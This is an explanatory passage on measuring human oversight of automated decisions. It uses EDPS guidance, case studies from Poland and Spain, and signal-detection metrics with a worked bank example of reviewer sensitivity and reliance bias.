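The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against the common belief that a system will hand over unusual cases to a person. It says that a system may not recognise the limits of its own abilities, and that even one that detects high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on. GPT-5-mini's uninformative confidence about deception shows how the first failure can happen.

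Reviewers are not always free to disagree with the system. In Poland, a public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. Their recorded decisions would have closely matched the algorithm's even if they knew when it was wrong.

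The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from an AI that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, which suggests that their advice discrimination was about zero with respect to fairness.

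An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS recognises that such a figure may reflect justified trust or uncritical acceptance. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how often the recommendation was right and what officers did when it was wrong.

The EDPS's non-binding suggestions include regular outside audits of how people use the system. It also discusses a proposal that organisations should publish the results of tests of human oversight. It does not offer a legal interpretation.

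### What an organisation would have to record

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat finding an AI's errors as a signal detection task. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both a reviewer's sensitivity and their response bias. They apply the same approach to unfair outputs, for which an organisation must choose a standard of fairness before it can say which overrides were right.

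To measure sensitivity and bias in everyday work, an organisation would need these records:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's answer and confidence before seeing the AI's | Finding disagreements, and calculating the type 2 AUC |
| The AI's answer and confidence, and what the reviewer saw | Checking whether the threshold sends the right cases |
| The final decision | Separating acceptances from overrides |
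| The correct answer, from a later outcome or an independent check | Calculating advice discrimination (d′) and reliance bias (c) |
| The correct answer for a random sample of cases the AI decided alone | Estimating the errors that never reach a reviewer |

Suppose a bank collects these records and finds 400 cases in which its reviewers first disagreed with the AI on a yes-or-no decision. The AI was right in 300 cases and wrong in 100. Reviewers accepted its advice in 210 of the cases where it was right (70%) and 50 of those where it was wrong (50%). These rates give a d′ of 0.52 and a c of −0.26, so the reviewers can partly tell good advice from bad and lean slightly towards accepting it.

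The reviewers' final decisions were right in 260 of the 400 cases, but accepting all the advice would have given 300. Only 50 of their 140 overrides were right. A manager who checked just the number of overrides could mistake this for effective oversight, as could one who checked just the wrong advice, half of which the reviewers caught. At this sensitivity (d′), the best criterion (c) would be about −2.1, which means accepting nearly all the advice.

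The bank could also check whether reviewers' first confidence ratings were higher in the 100 disputed cases they got right than in the 300 they got wrong. If the AUC for this comparison is close to 0.5, a confidence threshold will not help, and the bank could instead make it easier for reviewers to look up relevant facts.

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation would remove much of the time saved by using AI if done in every case, so an organisation might do it for a random sample. The EDPS suggests recording a prior decision as a way to detect automation bias when there is no hurry. Whoever establishes the correct answer should not see the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, because either could influence them. Two people who decide separately, as in Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking method, can provide a check on each other, but they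 may still make the same mistake.

An organisation that uses a routing threshold also has to keep checking some of the cases above it. Sinha and Pandey could calculate that their method would miss 29.1% of the errors only because bookkeepers had reviewed every entry. Once the system accepts 80% of entries without review, the organisation will find errors among them only if it checks a sample or customers report them, and those reports probably won't be representative.

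Measuring an individual reviewer takes many cases. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI in one of every ten cases would need 1,000 cases to produce 100 disagreements, which would just meet the minimum Rahnev recommends for measures of confidence. If the AI was right in 75 of those, the estimate of how often the reviewer overrides wrong advice would depend on only 25 cases, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A team's average would be much more precise, but it would not show which members need help.

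Planted test cases can supply answers more quickly. At airports, software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, records whether the screener notices them and shows the screener the result. The EDPS suggests using the technique to keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. An organisation could plant cases with known answers and wrong AI recommendations, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on the result.

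A test that plants cases with wrong AI recommendations would also have to plant cases with right ones. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If half the planted recommendations are wrong but only one in twenty is wrong in ordinary work, reviewers may learn to override more often than they should.
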